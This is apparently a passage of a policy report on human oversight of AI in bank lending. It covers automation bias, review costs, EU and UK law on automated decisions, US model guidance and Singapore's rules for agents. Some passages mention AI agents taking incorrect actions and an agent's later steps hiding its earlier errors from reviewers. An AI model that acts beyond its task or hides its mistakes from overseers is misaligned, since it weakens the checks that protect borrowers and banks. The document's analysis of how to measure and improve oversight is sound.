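The top two answers may describe the same problem. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. An employee at such a bank might call this automation bias and her manager might call it a bad incentive. The poll measures what bankers fear, while the evidence that reviewers actually defer comes from the experiments described earlier.

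### What self-reports can't show

If the helpful Reviewer A and the harmful Reviewer B from the first section worked at different banks, both banks would give the same answers to any survey that asked only whether people review recommendations and how often they change them.

Firms also can't report mistakes they never noticed. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders across many industries. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those able to monitor, detect and recover from errors across most of their agents said they had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. The true gap could be larger, since an organisation with poor monitoring would miss many of the errors it failed to stop. But the gap might also exist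 because better-run organisations give their agents easier tasks, and EY notes that the survey shows only correlation.

Researchers could learn more from surveys by asking firms how many recommendations reviewers changed last year, how many of those changes proved right, and how many deliberately planted errors reviewers caught. Many banks probably could not answer the last two questions.

### What human review costs

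In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article for the Singapore newspaper The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB writes that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running cost of an AI agent for banking customer service. Payments for the language model's use made up another 20% to 25%. The percentages leave out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. The oversight figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide for business leaders. It describes one type of task, and McKinsey gives no sample size or method for it.

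Oversight can make up a large share of the cost and still be inexpensive, because the rest of the cost may be tiny. McKinsey's other examples allow a rough estimate in dollars. An agent that signs up 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000, or $2 for each extra customer. If oversight makes up 70% to 75% of that $2, it costs about $1.40 to $1.50 per customer. McKinsey expects people to review 10% to 20% of such cases, so each review would cost between $7 and $15. At $60 an hour, that would pay for 7 to 15 minutes of a reviewer's time per case.

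This calculation combines figures from separate examples, so it is only a plausibility check. It suggests that the well-known percentage is compatible with fairly brief reviews. Whether these reviews are worth the money depends on the losses they prevent, which McKinsey does not estimate.

Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school described to American Banker a hypothetical agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying. A bank that reported only the three minutes would make the agent look very successful.

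McKinsey advises firms to redesign their work so that fewer cases need review. This is a safe way to save money if the agent makes fewer mistakes, but not if it has become worse at recognising them, as in Shaikh's simulation.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest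 the decision.

Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a lender has a reason to have an employee review the score before refusing credit, even if the employee never changes anything. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on the outcome. To count as human involvement, the review must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

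In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some companies that only supply scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When she asked about the data behind her score, SCHUFA explained the calculation only in general terms and argued that its clients made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

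The court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would have to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank usually wouldn't know. SCHUFA would know, but the rules on automated decisions wouldn't require it to explain the score to the customer.

The judgment makes the override rate relevant as legal evidence. The court set no percentage, but a lender that refuses 98 out of 100 applicants below a cut-off would struggle to argue that the score was only one factor among many. This gives lenders an incentive to encourage officers to change more results, so that decisions look less dependent on the score. Reviewer B's harmful overrides would help with this as much as Reviewer A's good ones.

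Under European law on automated decisions, a human reviewer counts only if she has some influence on the decision. But a lender does not have to show that this influence improves its decisions. UK law has moved in a similar direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

### Able to intervene

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The category does not cover loans to companies or securities trading. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.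 A separate article requires the bank using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but the EU postponed them until December 2027.

Article 14 describes what reviewers must be able to do but sets no required success rate. A bank could train its officers about automation bias, give them an override button and never check whether they catch any errors. A supervisor might argue that people were not effectively overseeing such a system, but the article sets no standard for measuring this. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since Skitka's training on automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other. The logs the Act requires could help a bank measure its reviewers' performance if it also records their decisions.

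Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, a borrower can demand an explanation of how a lender assessed her if the assessment involved automated processing of personal data. She can also give her own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell refused applicants about these rights. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages, and applies from 20 November 2026 through each member state's national law.

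The directive covers assessments that merely involve automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee confirm the score. It also lets the borrower explain whatever lowered her score, which gives the reviewer the kind of independent evidence that reviewers need under Amin and colleagues' theory.

But reviews on request can find only wrongful rejections, because nobody appeals against a bad approval. They also miss some wrongful rejections. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 would have repaid. If 300 ask for a review and the lender approves 60 of them, at least 940 wrongful rejections remain. The directive does not require the lender to estimate that number or to show that its reviewers judge appeals well.

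### US guidance on models

US regulators have mostly addressed the problem by focusing on the model. For fifteen years, guidance known as SR 11-7 set out how banks should validate and monitor their models. It was unusual in calling for evidence about overrides. Banks were to track how overrides performed and consider revising a model if overriding it consistently improved the results.

In April 2026, the federal banking agencies replaced their earlier guidance on models with SR 26-2. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) explains that the new guidance takes a risk-based approach to quantitative models and expressly excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore covers a statistical model that scores a loan, but not a language model that drafts the credit memo for that loan. Supervisory guidance describes what examiners expect to see but does not have the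 force of law, so it does not legally require banks to have a human reviewer or to prove that the reviewer helps.

Banks may not notice when an excluded tool starts to affect decisions. The same article describes a bank that buys software to organise borrowers' financial statements. The software later flags possible breaches of loan terms, then drafts the credit memo, and eventually the bank's risk ratings follow its output. Nobody decided that AI should influence the ratings, so nobody updated the credit policy or asked whether people could override the software and whether the bank tracked overrides.

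Other laws still apply to such a tool, including the rules on giving refused applicants specific reasons. Examiners can also ask questions without new guidance. Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, relays a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask banks in routine examinations what human oversight they have over automated systems. A bank can answer by describing its procedures, but it would need data on reviewers' decisions to show whether the oversight works.

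### Singapore's rules for agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Pan writes that under these guidelines, firms should match their controls to their risks and to the scale and nature of their AI use. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risks.

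A second document, the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework, covers AI agents while they are working. According to Pan, it gives more detailed guidance on how firms can authorise and record an agent's actions and escalate them for human review. This approach suits agents better than requiring a person to approve every decision, because an agent may take dozens of small steps before it does anything important. With a record of each proposed action and each reviewer's response, a bank would also have most of what it needs to measure human review, but it would still have to find out which responses were right.

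Pan argues that banks should gather evidence on where human intervention catches serious problems, where it changes what the agent does and where it only adds delay. He would reserve human judgement for cases such as a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient, and leave routine document handling to the agent. MongoDB sells database software to companies that build AI systems, so it would benefit from wider use of agents, but the proposal follows the same logic as the cost-based escalation rule.

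### Several checks or one accountable manager

Regulators disagreed in 2026 about where people should intervene. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, wants people to check the results at numerous points when banks use AI for credit assessments, not only at the end of a long chain of AI processes. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, said this in an interview reported in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*.

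Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned the reliance on a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in individual decisions. They considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. Firms had already complained that established controls were coming under strain as generative AI and agents moved into core processes, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*. Those firms would also save money if regulators required fewer reviewers.

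The best place for a check depends on whether mistakes remain visible. Suppose an agent assesses a loan in five steps, and a bank employee has 12 minutes to review each file. In the earlier fraud-alert example, a 12-minute review caught 90% of frauds and a 2.4-minute review caught 40%. Assume the same rates apply to the agent's errors, and that each 2.4-minute check can catch only errors from its own step.

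| Arrangement | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|
| Five checks of 2.4 minutes, one after each step | 40% |
| One 12-minute check at the end | 90% × share of errors still visible at the end |

The final check is better than the EBA's approach if more than about 44% of errors are still visible in the finished file. It is worse if the agent's later steps hide most of its earlier mistakes, for example by summarising a misread payslip as a single income figure. A bank could estimate the share of visible errors by planting some at each step and counting how many an expert with plenty of time can find in the finished file. Hiring enough people for five full reviews would catch more errors, but the bank would pay for an hour of work on every loan.

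EU and UK officials are closer in their positions than headlines suggest, as both want human oversight of AI. Alain Otaegui, a policy expert at the EBA, accepts extensive automation in identity checks and fraud detection, provided that banks keep "some minimum level of human on the loop", which usually means a person who monitors the system and can intervene but does not approve each case. The FCA still expects human oversight, clear triggers for escalation, and senior managers who are personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

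Holding managers accountable for bad decisions has an advantage over requiring a fixed number of checks, because it gives them a reason to find out which reviews work and to stop those that don't. In a November 2026 speech that Legal 500 summarises, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, also emphasised accountability, along with governance and transparency, and did not ask for new rules. He argued that firms have always delegated decisions to agents whose aims may differ from their own, so AI agents do not make this risk new.

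The comparison has limits. A bank manager does not approve every loan her officers make, but they know she can reward, retrain or dismiss them, whereas an AI agent has no job to lose. The manager may also be held accountable too late, because a bad loan can take years to default and she may have moved to another bank by then.

### The case against oversight rules

Ben Green, whose experiments with Chen tested how people use risk scores, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably perform the oversight they require. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the employee who has the final say. They also let agencies and software suppliers shift responsibility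 for the algorithm's failures onto that employee.

Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and reject it. A private bank's customers can't reject its scoring model in this way, but a financial regulator could still require evidence by refusing to count human review as a safeguard unless the bank has tested it.

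One reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. Pan notes that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. A refused borrower may also want someone to hear her explanation and tell her why the bank refused. She could reasonably value this even if the reviewer upholds nine refusals out of ten and is less accurate than the model.

This reply is convincing for appeals. It is a weaker justification for having an employee approve hundreds of recommendations a day, because he never hears from the borrowers and has little time to understand the decisions he signs. Holding him accountable may protect his employer more than the borrower. If tests showed that his routine approvals did no good, the bank could drop them and spend the money on people who handle appeals. In the EU, its decisions would then clearly be solely automated, so it would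 need one of the exceptions in Article 22, though it probably needed one already if he had no real influence.

The FCA has taken a small step towards requiring evidence that human review works. Legal 500 reports that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. A near miss that a reviewer caught is evidence that review can work. However, a bank whose reviewers miss everything would have none to report, and could look safer than one whose reviewers are alert. To tell them apart, the FCA would also need each bank to plant errors and report how many its reviewers caught. It would have to treat a poor result as a reason to fix the review, and penalise only banks that ignored the result or never ran the test.
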